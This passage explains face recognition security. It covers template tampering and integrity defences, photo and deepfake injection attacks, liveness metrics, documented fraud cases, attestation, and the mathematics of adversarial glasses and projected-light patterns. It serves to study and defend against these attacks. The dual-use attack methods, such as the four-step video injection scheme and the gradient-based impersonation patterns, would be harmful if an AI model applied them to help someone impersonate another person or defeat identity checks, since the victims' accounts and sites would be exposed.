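ZKTeco, a Chinese manufacturer, sells door terminals that recognise faces and store the records on the device. In June 2024 the security company Kaspersky described 24 flaws in one of these terminals. Some let an attacker on the same network read files, including biometric data. Others let the attacker write files, and so add a stranger's photograph to the list of authorised people. Another let a visitor pass as an authorised user by holding a specially made QR code up to the camera, with no change to the records.

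| System | What an attacker needs | What a planted record opens |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello for Business without ESS | administrator rights on the computer | network accounts of people enrolled on it |
| BioStar 2, August 2019 | the address of the open database | doors at the customers' sites |
| ZKTeco terminal, 2024 | a network connection to the terminal | doors that the terminal controls |

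A central database like BioStar 2 exposes many customers at once, but its operator can close it in a day. Attackers have to compromise terminals one at a time, but each owner has to install the fix. Neither product had a step like the signed login request in Windows Hello, so whether the door opened depended only on the stored record.

Well-documented public cases of employees altering stored face templates are much harder to find than demonstrations that it can be done. This is only weak evidence that such tampering is rare, because a successful attack is logged under the victim's name and can go unnoticed, and a company that does discover one has little reason to publish it. Many insiders also have simpler options, such as enrolling an accomplice under a false name.

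### Hashes, keyed codes and signatures

The Windows database shows why a plain hash is not enough to detect tampering. A hash reveals accidental damage, but anyone can compute it, so an attacker who can change both a record and its hash can make them match again. The header's encryption was supposed to prevent this, but it failed against administrators.

A keyed code, which cryptographers call a message authentication code, mixes a secret key into the calculation. Without the key, the clerk can't compute the right code for the altered record. But checking a code requires the same key as making one. If a company has 50 doors that check records, all 50 hold the key, and a thief who extracts it from one door can forge records for the other 49.

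With signatures, the doors hold only the public key.

| Protection | Needed to check a record | Needed to forge one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | nothing secret | write access |
| Keyed code | the secret key | write access and the secret key, which every door holds |
| Signature | the public key | write access and the enrolment office's private key |

Whichever method the operator chooses, the calculation has to include the account identifier. Otherwise a clerk can move a template and its code to another row, and the code will still be valid.

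A signature stays valid after the office deletes the record, so an insider who kept a copy can restore the access of someone who left the company. It also protects only against people who can change the database, so someone who controls the door's software can remove the check.

The second gap explains why signatures would not have protected Windows Hello. A single laptop enrols its owner, stores the template and checks it. If the laptop signs its own records, an administrator can make it sign a false one. If a company server signs them instead, the administrator can still alter the program that verifies the signature. The comparison has to run somewhere the administrator can't reach, as it does with ESS. A separate chip that stores the templates, performs the comparison and returns only a signed result would also work.

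### Two people and a record of every change

Neither isolated hardware nor a signature can verify that an enrolment is honest. If an enrolment clerk stores Berta's face under Anna's name, the resulting record is still valid.

Operators can require two employees for each enrolment or change, one to capture the face and the other to check the person's documents and approve the record. If the doors accept only records with both signatures, a corrupt clerk needs an accomplice. The second employee has to see the person, because someone who approves 200 requests a day from a screen will soon approve them without checking. A small office may not have two people to spare, and a personal laptop usually has only its owner.

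An append-only log helps to find changes that other checks missed. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing entry 500 of 1,000 changes every hash from there to the end. The operator regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company's administration, such as an auditor, so an insider can't rewrite the history without contradicting that person's copy. The log also solves the problem with deleted records, provided the doors check it for the current version of each record.

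An administrator who edits the database file directly doesn't create a log entry. A nightly comparison of the database with the log would reveal a planted template, but not one that the attacker removed before the comparison ran. To catch that, the door has to record a hash of the template it used each time. For Windows, David and Oßwald recommend a simpler form of monitoring, which raises an alarm when any program other than the biometric service opens or changes the template database, because only that service should ever do so. An administrator may be able to switch off the alarm on the computer, which is a reason to send the events to another machine immediately.

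### Splitting a face into shares

Another approach is to keep any single storage site from holding a complete face. Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Noise to Meaning*, apply it to the pictures used for training, not to templates. They cut each face into six patches: the eyes, the eyebrows, the nose and the mouth. Then they combine each patch with random bits using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

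If four bits of a patch are 1011 and the random bits are 0110, combining them with XOR gives 1101. One institution stores 1101 and another party keeps 0110. Each string alone looks random, but XORing the two returns 1011. Anyone who can delete the random bits can make the face permanently unrecoverable, which is useful when somebody withdraws consent.

This gives perfect secrecy but no integrity. If an employee flips the first bit of the stored 1101 to get 0101, the reconstruction gives 0011, which is the original with its first bit flipped. The employee has changed the face without seeing it, and could corrupt training data this way.

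Muhammed and colleagues therefore hide each share in an ordinary picture, such as a landscape or an X-ray, and add two checks. The first is a hash of the hidden bits. The second is a faint watermark across the whole picture, which contains the share's number, its date and part of the hash. The table shows what each check detects, according to their analysis.

| Change to a share | Hash | Watermark | Both together |
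|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden bit flipped | detected | missed | detected |
| Whole share replaced | missed | detected | detected |
| 10% of the border cropped | may miss | detected | more than 98% |
| Picture scaled to 90% | missed | detected | at least 92% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | missed | detected | at least 85% |

The row for a replaced share describes the same trick the clerk used. The replacement can have a hash that matches its own contents, and only the watermark ties the picture to a particular place in the collection.

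Muhammed and colleagues report an overall detection rate of more than 99.9%, but the last three rows don't support it. They report a false alarm rate below 0.15%. Their filtered collection has about 1.16 million pictures with seven shares each, so if that rate applies to each share, a full check could raise up to about 12,000 false alarms. The checks need only 54 bytes and about an eighth of a millisecond per share.

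An operator could split templates in the same way, but would have to reassemble them for every comparison, and whoever controls the computer that does this could read or replace them. The published design has a similar weak point in the trusted third party that photographs the faces, cuts them up, makes the shares and keeps the random bits. The hash and watermark checks also depend on one master key, so an insider who has it can make an altered share pass both.

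## Trusted capture: fake faces and injected video

A face recognition system can only compare the picture it receives, even if its network is uncorrupted and its database is intact. The input premise is that this picture comes from a genuine camera pointed at a living person at that moment. Holding up a photograph of Anna, as in the earlier example, breaks this premise, and so does playing a recording of her from last week.

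The premise mostly holds at a staffed border gate. The border agency chose the camera, keeps the computer in a locked cabinet, and posts an officer who would probably notice a traveller in a silicone mask. A bank that lets people open accounts with a selfie has none of these protections. The applicant supplies the phone, including its camera and operating system, so if the applicant is a fraudster, all of the bank's evidence passes through the fraudster's equipment. Unlocking a phone falls in between. A thief can hold anything in front of the camera, but usually can't alter the software without first unlocking the phone.

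### Showing a fake face and injecting one

In a presentation attack, an attacker shows a genuine camera a fake or altered face, such as a printed photo, a face on a tablet screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's picture with a different one before the network computes the embedding, so the fake never has to appear in front of a camera.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of international standard 25456, describes an injection attack as a false picture or video combined with a method of getting it into the system. One of its examples is a deepfake video, in which software has put the victim's face on the attacker's head, fed in through a virtual webcam, a program that other programs treat as a camera. A developer can try to recognise the deepfake, detect the virtual webcam, or both.

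Even a perfect liveness check can't determine where a picture came from. Suppose a bank's check always determines correctly whether a video shows a living person. Berta steals a video that Anna recorded of herself last week for another company, and injects it. The check correctly passes the video, because it does show a living woman. The check calculates its result from the pixels, so the result is the same whether those pixels come straight from a camera or from a file. Criminals do replay genuine photos and videos of their victims in this way, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026).

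The bank can make old recordings less useful by asking for unpredictable movements. If its app requests three different movements out of five in random order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible sequences, and a recording of one sequence fits only one request in 60. But software that can animate Anna's photograph on demand can produce all 60, so the bank then has to recognise a forgery, which is a different problem from recognising a replay.

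### What gives a fake away

Liveness checks use several kinds of cue, and each has its own blind spot.

| Cue | What the check looks for | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | print dots, screen patterns, odd reflections | a good print in front of a poor camera |
| Depth | whether the nose is closer than the ears | a three-dimensional mask |
| Infrared | whether the surface reflects infrared light as skin does | prints or masks made of suitable materials |
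| Challenge and response | whether the person blinks or turns when asked | a person in a mask, or a video generated on demand |

Texture is the cheapest cue to check because it needs only an ordinary camera and a network trained on pictures of real and fake faces. As described earlier, someone who poisons that training can make the check accept a chosen fake. Depth and infrared need extra hardware. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face and calculates a depth map from them, so a flat photograph fails. Infrared works well against screens because they emit hardly any of it, so a face on a tablet looks dark to an infrared camera.

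A website that accepts any webcam gets neither a depth map nor an infrared picture. It has to rely on texture and challenges, the cues an injected video can imitate most easily.

### From two error rates to one

A liveness check can wrongly reject a live person or accept a fake. A fake that passes the liveness check still has to match the victim's template, so testers also measure the whole system. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) as the share of attack presentations the system accepts for a given kind of fake.

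The supplier ID R&D gives an example with 10,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 fakes. The liveness check wrongly rejects 420 genuine attempts and lets four fakes through. The comparison step then rejects five more genuine attempts and one of the four fakes. The IAPAR is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, and the system rejects 425 of the 10,000 genuine attempts, nearly all because of the liveness check.

The definition covers one kind of fake at a time because an average could hide a serious weakness. A system that rejects every print and accepts every silicone mask might have a low average error rate if the tester used mostly prints. The FIDO rules have become stricter. A January 2018 draft allowed an IAPAR of almost 50% for the worst kind of fake. The limit became 7% in 2020, and since 2021 the rules have offered two levels, with limits of 15% and 7%.

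NIST also uses 7% in its guidelines for online identity, revised in July 2025. The enrolment volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) requires an IAPAR below 7% for any face captured remotely. The volume on logging in (NIST, 2025) requires a liveness check for faces and recommends the same limit. Both require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better. A system could therefore meet the guidelines and still be almost 700 times as likely to accept a good fake as to accept a stranger's bare face.

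Repeated attempts make this worse. A login system with a suitable liveness check may allow ten failures in a row before it has to impose delays, and 100 before it has to switch face recognition off. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 52% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a photograph that has failed nine times will probably fail again. But an attacker can also adjust the angle or the light between attempts. NIST allows face recognition only in combination with a physical device that the user has registered, so an impostor also needs the victim's phone or security key.

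### Phones that open for a photograph

A printed photo of the phone's owner is about the simplest fake there is. In May 2023, *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reported that such photos had unlocked 19 of the 48 new phones tested since August 2022, or 40%. The testers used an office printer and ordinary paper, and the resolution was not particularly high. The phones that failed cost from £90 to £950.

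Three years later the results were worse. By March 2026, 133 of 208 phones (64%) had failed, according to Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. The Dutch consumers' association found that a photograph opened 92 of 133 phones (69%), according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). European consumer groups often share laboratory tests, so the Dutch and British results may overlap.

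These are percentages of phone models, not of phones in use. All the Apple phones in the 2023 test passed, and Apple sells many phones of a few models, so the share of people whose phone can be unlocked with a photograph is probably lower.

Most of the phones that failed use a single ordinary camera, but phones can pass without special hardware. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also work from a flat picture, and they use machine learning to meet Android's highest security class, which requires phones to accept fakes at most 7% of the time. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed, after the S25 series had failed.

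Several manufacturers answered that face unlock is there for convenience. Honor and Fairphone pointed out that their simpler systems are not meant for payments, and Android doesn't let its lowest class of face recognition approve important actions in other companies' apps. A photograph therefore shouldn't open a banking app on these phones. But it does give a thief the owner's messages and email, and many services let people reset a password by email.

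Which? also cites a voluntary European standard that allows flat face recognition to be fooled at most once in 50,000 attempts, and suggests that the failing phones may exceed this limit. But the figure is probably a false match rate (FMR), which wouldn't cover photographs of the owner.

### A tax fraud without a camera

In an injection attack in China, a group deceived a government platform's identity check to issue false tax invoices, as South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reported in March 2021. Prosecutors in Shanghai valued the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. That is the invoices' face value, so the tax lost was presumably smaller. Two suspects, Wu and Zhou, had been in the business since 2018.

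The scheme had four steps:

1. The group bought personal details and high-resolution photographs on an online black market.
2. An app turned each photograph into a video in which the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth.
3. During the identity check, a specially prepared phone sent this video to the platform, and its camera never started.
4. The platform accepted the video, and the group's registered shell company could issue invoices to its clients.

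The check required movement, which would have stopped somebody holding up a photograph. But these four movements are the usual ones, so the group could prepare them in advance. The platform also couldn't detect that the camera was off, because its only information about the camera came from the phone.

### Later cases

The closest recent parallel is in Spain, where police arrested a man in August 2026 over 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he wanted digital certificates, which let their holder sign documents with legal effect. The company that issues them checked applicants by live video. The man, who has not been convicted, is accused of using deepfake software to change his face and a lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine documents. The software failed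 briefly and showed his real face. Such software normally replaces the camera's video with its own, which would make this an injection attack, but the report doesn't describe how the software was connected to the video call.

Other court cases show that a fake face was used, but not how it reached the system. A court heard that a man in the Netherlands had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with doctored images of his own face, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He collected some of the identity documents he used by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking applicants for copies. He received two and a half years in prison, according to van Dijke (2026) in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*. In Brazil, a gang used deepfakes, simulated videos and realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts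 on the government portal Gov.br, writes Souza Júnior (2025) in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*.

Whether a fake face gets an attacker into an account can depend on what else the service asks for. In October 2024 a court in Nanjing, China, sentenced a man named Fu to four and a half years for getting into 23 people's payment accounts with face-swapping software. CCTV's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025) reports that he tried several payment platforms and succeeded on only one, where a face alone was enough to change the password. He had bought the data of 1.95 million people and spent 15,996 yuan of a victim's money on two phones.

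The prosecutor said a second check would have stopped Fu, but one did not stop Wu, a student in Changsha. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* covered his case in August 2026. Wu's accomplices posed as customer service staff and persuaded victims to install remote control apps, which gave Wu their payment codes and photographs. He used both to reset the victims' payment passwords. The group took more than 50,000 yuan in four months, and Wu was sentenced to 22 months in prison.

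### How the standards state the premise

Until recently, test standards did not cover injected video. The ISO/IEC 30107 series identifies nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system but deals only with the first, where a person presents something to the camera. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification on injection attacks for the European market. The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25456 builds on it and is meant to apply worldwide.

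NIST's guidelines now come close to stating the input premise outright. NIST gives as a reason for limiting the use of biometrics that the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks". It adds that a liveness check works as intended only if the operator can also trust the sensor. Temoshok and colleagues write that every form of remote identity check is in some way vulnerable to injected forgeries. In their view a liveness check helps, because the attacker then has to inject something that also looks alive, but it is not sufficient. They set these rules for remote enrolment:

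| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Liveness check with an IAPAR below 7% | required |
| Controls that raise confidence in a genuine sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras or emulated phones | required |
| Analysis of all pictures and video for signs of forgery | required |
| Authenticated and protected connections | required |
| Authentication of the camera, or signed evidence about the device | recommended |
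| Search for traces of known deepfake tools | recommended |

The required control on the sensor is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the applicant's phone. An app that looks for a virtual camera depends on the phone's operating system to identify the active camera, and an attacker who controls the operating system can make it return a false answer. Developers can make this laborious, and their checks probably deter many fraudsters with ready-made tools, but the checks still run on the attacker's phone. Signed evidence is harder to fake, but the guidelines only recommend it.

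Temoshok and colleagues require training for employees who check applicants by live video. The employees should look for delays, poor synchronisation and skin whose tone or sharpness doesn't fit. They also have to ask applicants to do unpredictable things, such as passing an object between the face and the camera. Face-changing software often fails briefly when something covers part of the face.

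Private companies can follow the guidelines voluntarily. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against them, has added injection attacks to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The US Department of Homeland Security also runs its own tests, known as RIVR, for companies that verify identity remotely. Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department was extending the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026.

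### What a laboratory pass is worth

Suppose a laboratory tries one kind of mask 42 times and the system rejects it every time. If the true acceptance rate were 7%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.93^42 is about 0.047. The laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that the rate for this mask is below 7%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. It has also learned little about a better mask or the same mask in front of a cheaper phone.

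Injection attacks are harder to summarise in a rate. Once an attacker has found a way to replace the camera's video on a certain phone, it may work every time until the developer closes the gap. The ISO/IEC draft therefore also rates how much effort an attack takes to develop and carry out. A pass in such an evaluation means the laboratory, with the time and skills it had, didn't find an attack easy enough to count as a failure. A criminal group may have more time, and next year's deepfake software will be better than what the laboratory used.

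The draft also excludes cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips from evaluation, although they provide the strongest evidence of where a picture came from. A tester who follows it could pass a product whose signing keys are badly protected. A test of the face check also doesn't cover a platform's rules for using it. The platform that Fu deceived might have had an excellent certificate and still let a face alone change a password.

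Suppliers are less cautious when they advertise their passes. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, announced that its product had passed a CEN/TS 18099 test at the "high" level, which the accredited laboratory Ingenium Biometrics carried out in September 2025. iProov calls the specification the only global standard for detecting injection attacks, whereas the ISO/IEC draft describes it as a document for the European market. One of the four editors of the FIDO test rules is from iProov and another is from Amazon. This is normal in standards work, because few other people know the subject well, but it means sellers help decide what counts as passing.

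Statistics on the number of attacks need even more caution. CyberSec24 cites a figure from Entrust, which sells identity checks, that deepfake detections rose by 165% in a year. Suppose a supplier ran one million checks last year, caught 60% of the attacks and counted 1,000 detections. This year it runs two million checks, catches 80% and counts 2,650. Detections have risen by 165%, but attacks per million checks have stayed at about 1,660. Entrust's figure may well reflect a real increase, and the court cases suggest the problem is serious. But the supplier can't count the attacks it misses, and it earns more when its customers are worried.

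### Signed evidence from the device

Device attestation lets a server check what kind of device it is dealing with, without relying on the word of an app that the attacker may have altered. It usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key into a protected chip in the phone and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a customer wants to open an account, the bank sends the phone a fresh random number.
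3. The chip signs the number together with a description of the phone, including the model, whether the operating system is the original one, and which app is asking.
4. The bank checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an earlier signature. According to NIST, such a statement can also include other details, such as how secure and accurate the biometric sensor is.

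This evidence concerns the phone, not the picture, so the bank has to infer that an unaltered phone running the bank's app will send only what its camera captured. Signed camera data removes the need for this inference. The camera, or a protected part of the phone connected directly to it, signs each picture together with the bank's random number, so replacing the picture on the way makes the signature invalid. Windows Hello's Enhanced Sign-in Security relies on a similar direct connection.

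A signature can't distinguish a face from a photograph of one. If Berta holds a tablet showing Anna's face in front of an honest camera, the camera will sign a perfect picture of the tablet. That face may even be one that she rebuilt from a stolen template. The operator therefore needs a liveness check as well:

| What Berta does | Perfect liveness check alone | Signed camera data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
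| Shows the camera a photograph of Anna | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Injects a stolen video of the living Anna | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Injects the same video and signs it with a key taken from a phone | accepted | accepted | accepted |

In the last row, the bank's security depends on the phone's manufacturer, which may have no dealings with the bank. The manufacturer has to keep the factory keys secret, build chips whose keys can't be extracted, and revoke any key that leaks. It also has to repair flaws quickly, because an attacker who can take over a phone while its chip still reports it as unaltered can use the same flaw on every phone of that model. The bank can check the signature but has no practical way to check whether the manufacturer does these things.

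The server depends on the phone even more if the phone also compares the faces. NIST recommends this arrangement for logins because comparing them on a central server lets attackers work on a larger scale. But the server then receives only a signed result and no picture, so it can't check for signs of forgery itself.

Attestation also excludes honest people. Somebody who has installed an independent operating system may fail the check even though the phone is secure, because the manufacturer decides what counts as original. Many old phones and ordinary webcams can't produce signed evidence. If the bank lets their owners use a website that doesn't require this evidence, fraudsters will use the website too. The bank could send these customers to a branch, where it owns the camera and an employee is watching, but many banks offer selfie checks so that they can run fewer branches.

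## Adversarial inputs: images optimised against the model

Berta may be able to pass as Anna by wearing glasses printed with a pattern she has calculated to make the network place her embedding close to Anna's template. This requires no tampering with the camera, the network or the database. The camera signs a genuine picture, and the liveness check correctly finds a live person.

The glasses break the last part of the input premise, that the software processes the image as its developer intended. Developers expect images to vary because people age, turn their heads and stand in bad light, and because cameras add noise. Networks learn from this variation, and testers measure the false match rate (FMR) on it. The variation does not depend on the network's parameters. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered in a calculated direction so that the network makes a particular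 error.

### Disguises, spoofs and triggers

A disguise, such as a false beard, hides features without any calculation. A spoof, such as a photograph or mask of Anna, copies her face, so the network correctly rates it as similar to hers. A backdoor trigger works because someone trained the network to respond to it. An adversarial pattern needs neither Anna's likeness nor a corrupted network, but an attacker has to compute it for a particular network, and it may not work on another.

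Master faces and the patterns worn at enrolment are also optimised against clean networks. A master face targets many people at once, and an enrolment pattern targets a template that already contains that pattern. Most of the attacks below target one person's ordinary template.

An attacker may instead want to avoid recognition, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation and others call evasion or dodging. A wanted man walking past a camera only has to move his embedding away from his own template, in any direction, whereas Berta has to move hers into one particular region to impersonate Anna.

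### The calculation

Let x be the picture of Berta, f the network and t Anna's template. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise cos( f(x + M ⊙ δ), t ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The mask M contains a 1 for each value the attacker may change and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position. For an invisible change, M is 1 everywhere and ε is tiny. For printed glasses, M is 1 only on the frames, but ε can span the full range from black to white. To evade recognition, the attacker minimises the similarity to his own template instead.

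An attacker with access to the network's parameters can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the score rises as each value in the picture increases. The simplest method raises every value with a positive gradient by ε and lowers every value with a negative gradient by ε.

A linear example shows why tiny changes can be enough. An aligned colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that every gradient has a size of 0.001 and that each value changes by 4/255, or about 0.016, which is hard to see. One value then moves the score by only 0.000016. If the signs of the changes are random, as with camera noise, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is

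√37,632 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.003

If the attacker chooses every sign to match the gradient, nothing cancels:

37,632 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.59

The chosen change has 194 times the effect of the random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. A tester could add random noise to millions of pictures without finding the chosen change.

The linear estimate exaggerates large effects. Adding it to Berta's earlier score of 0.44 would give 1.03, but a cosine can't exceed 1. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

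An attacker wearing glasses can change fewer values, but can change each one by more. If the frames cover 6.5% of the image, the attacker controls about 2,400 values. Changing each by a quarter of the full range gives a linear estimate of 0.61, about the same as before.

### One brightness step

In *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) measured the effect on a public network trained on the VGGFace2 collection. The attacks were digital and white-box, and altered one picture in each of 400 pairs that the system had classified correctly. The pairs were split evenly between pictures of the same person and pictures of two different people. The threshold was very loose, with an FMR of about 8%. The table shows the share of decisions that the attack reversed, with the size of the change converted to the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary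 image.

| Largest change, in brightness steps | Impersonation, one update | Impersonation, seven updates | Evasion, seven updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 29.0% | 32.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.8 | 43.5% | 55.5% | 27.5% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 72.0% | 39.0% |
| 1.3 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so the fourth row shows the smallest change that an attacker could save. This one-step change reversed the decision for 72% of the pairs of different people.

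Impersonation was easier than evasion here, largely because of the threshold. On average, two pictures of the same person scored 0.61 and pictures of two different people scored −0.01, and the threshold was 0.23. Evasion therefore had to lower a typical score by 0.38, while impersonation had to raise one by only 0.24. At a threshold of 0.45, evasion would need a change of 0.16 and impersonation 0.46, so evasion would probably be easier. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier.

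### Printed glasses

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues published the best-known physical attack in 2016, in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed patterns on paper and stuck them onto ordinary glasses frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. To make the patterns still work after printing and during small head movements, they optimised each one over several photographs of the wearer, favoured smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels, and penalised colours that the printer couldn't reproduce.

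The test was physical and white-box, with three wearers photographed indoors. The networks chose from closed lists of 10 and 143 people, and an impersonation succeeded if the victim was the network's first choice, with no similarity threshold to meet. The wearers evaded recognition in at least 80% of the photographs. Impersonation was less reliable. A man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his photographs, but another wearer passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%.

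Other researchers soon built attacks into different wearable items. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes a cap with small infrared lamps under its peak and a printed forehead sticker that worked against ArcFace. Face masks became a convenient option during the pandemic. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) covers a mask printed with a "universal" pattern, which isn't tailored to one wearer.

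### What an attacker needs to know

Most operators don't publish their networks. An attacker without access can compute the pattern on a stand-in, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer often succeeds because networks trained for the same task rely on similar features.

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues tested which information helps an attacker most. They gave the simulated attacker the target's training data, its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), both, or neither. An attacker who didn't know the architecture used four other architectures together as a surrogate. The table shows the results for evasion with patterned glasses frames digitally added to the pictures. The networks chose from closed lists of 100 people, so there was no similarity threshold.

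| Target | Neither known | Data known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the architecture at least tripled the success rate, while knowing the data hardly helped. Attacks that made faint changes to the whole picture depended less on knowing either, and against the 50-layer network, knowing the data helped more than knowing the architecture.

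The result may partly reflect how Tong and colleagues built the networks. They made each target by retraining a public network to recognise the 100 people. If they built the surrogates the same way, an attacker who "knew the architecture" also started with the parameters the target had before retraining. An operator who adapts a popular public network would then have reason not to reveal which one, although an attacker can try the few popular ones in turn.

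Open-set systems did worse. When the attacker had no knowledge of the target and the threshold was set for an FMR of one in 1,000, digital glasses let 79% of 100 test photographs evade VGGFace and 54% evade FaceNet. Both networks are old, and these figures are again for evasion.

### Impersonation through unknown networks

Recent impersonation attacks alter a picture in an image generator's internal representation rather than adding noise to its pixels. The generator then produces the altered picture, so the change looks like part of a natural face. *DiffAttack* (2026) minimises the distance to the victim's embedding across several surrogate networks at once. A change that fools all of them is more likely to fool a network that the attacker has never seen.

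Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, tested a similar method on four networks, each time using three as surrogates and attacking the fourth. The test was digital and black-box, with a threshold set for an FMR of one in 100. These are the success rates for 1,000 pictures from one collection, each aimed at one of five victims:

| Picture | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
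| Unaltered | 2.1% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| TI-DIM (2019), pixel noise | 34.1% | 60.5% | 13.3% | 51.3% |
| P3-Mask (2024), pixel noise | 71.3% | 80.9% | 58.4% | 67.6% |
| Adv-TGD (2026) | 90.6% | 94.8% | 63.4% | 96.2% |

Transfer has clearly improved since 2019, and a new picture takes less than 90 seconds to make on one data-centre processor. But the threshold is extremely loose, and a border gate works at an FMR 10,000 times lower. MobileFace accepted 13.6% of the unaltered pictures, presumably because some of the five victims resemble many people. Kim and colleagues point out that studies of impersonation have mostly used medium-security thresholds, and an attack that does well at those can fail almost every time at a strict one.

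Ahmadieh and Karimian also found that their method changes the jawline, eye shape and apparent depth of the face more than it changes the fine pixel noise. The altered picture therefore takes on some of the victim's real features, much like a morph. This probably helps it transfer to other networks, since any good network has to respond to those features. For the same reason, a better network may not reject the picture.

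### Patterns of light

An attacker can project a pattern onto a face instead of printing it, and can switch victims in seconds. In 2020, *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* showed that this was feasible with a webcam and an ordinary projector. The attack is difficult because the projector distorts colours and blurs fine detail, and skin absorbs part of the light, so the camera doesn't record the pattern as the computer drew it. The pattern also has to land in the right place.

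Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, built these effects into the calculation. They model how projected and natural light combine on skin and how a camera processes the result, then optimise a three-dimensional pattern through the whole simulation. Since light doesn't cover the face, they expect the attack to get past liveness checks that reject masks. They tested it digitally and physically. The attacker lines up the pattern's eyebrows, eyes and nose with his own, and *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) reports that alignment was a negligible problem in 50 physical tests. The skin model uses a reflectance curve for Asian skin, so attackers with other skin types would probably need a different curve.

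Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give detailed scores for a comparable attack in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*. They filmed each attacker briefly from slightly different angles, computed one pattern that worked for five of the views, and projected it with a portable projector in an office with fixed lighting. Grey patterns mostly kept more of their effect when projected than coloured ones did. The table shows the average similarity to the victim for five real people, first in the digital simulation and then in front of a phone camera. Each threshold is the one at which the network was most accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

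| Pattern computed on | ArcFace (threshold 0.28) | MobileFace (threshold 0.21) | FaceNet (threshold 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| MobileFace | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| FaceNet | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.88 → 0.68 |

Scores fell by about 14% on average from the simulation to the camera, but nearly every physical attack succeeded, including those on networks the attacker hadn't used. Jiang and colleagues counted the best of three photographs, which is realistic for a device that allows three attempts.

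Fewer of these patterns would pass under a strict threshold. On the version of ArcFace that Kim and colleagues used, an FMR of one in a million corresponds to a threshold of 0.54. If a similar value applies here, patterns computed on ArcFace itself would still pass on average (0.67), but those computed on the other two networks would fail (0.47 and 0.46). Ten photographs sent to commercial services received mean confidence scores of 70.2% from Face++, 80.7% from Baidu and 45.8% from Tencent. Without the services' thresholds, these figures don't show how many would have passed.

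Jiang and colleagues also projected patterns onto masks and onto plastic and plaster heads, and these scored about as high as living people, so the network was evidently responding mostly to the light. Their calculation starts from a grey picture of the victim, so the pattern may be partly a portrait, which would place the attack somewhere between an adversarial example and a spoof.

### A competition in defence

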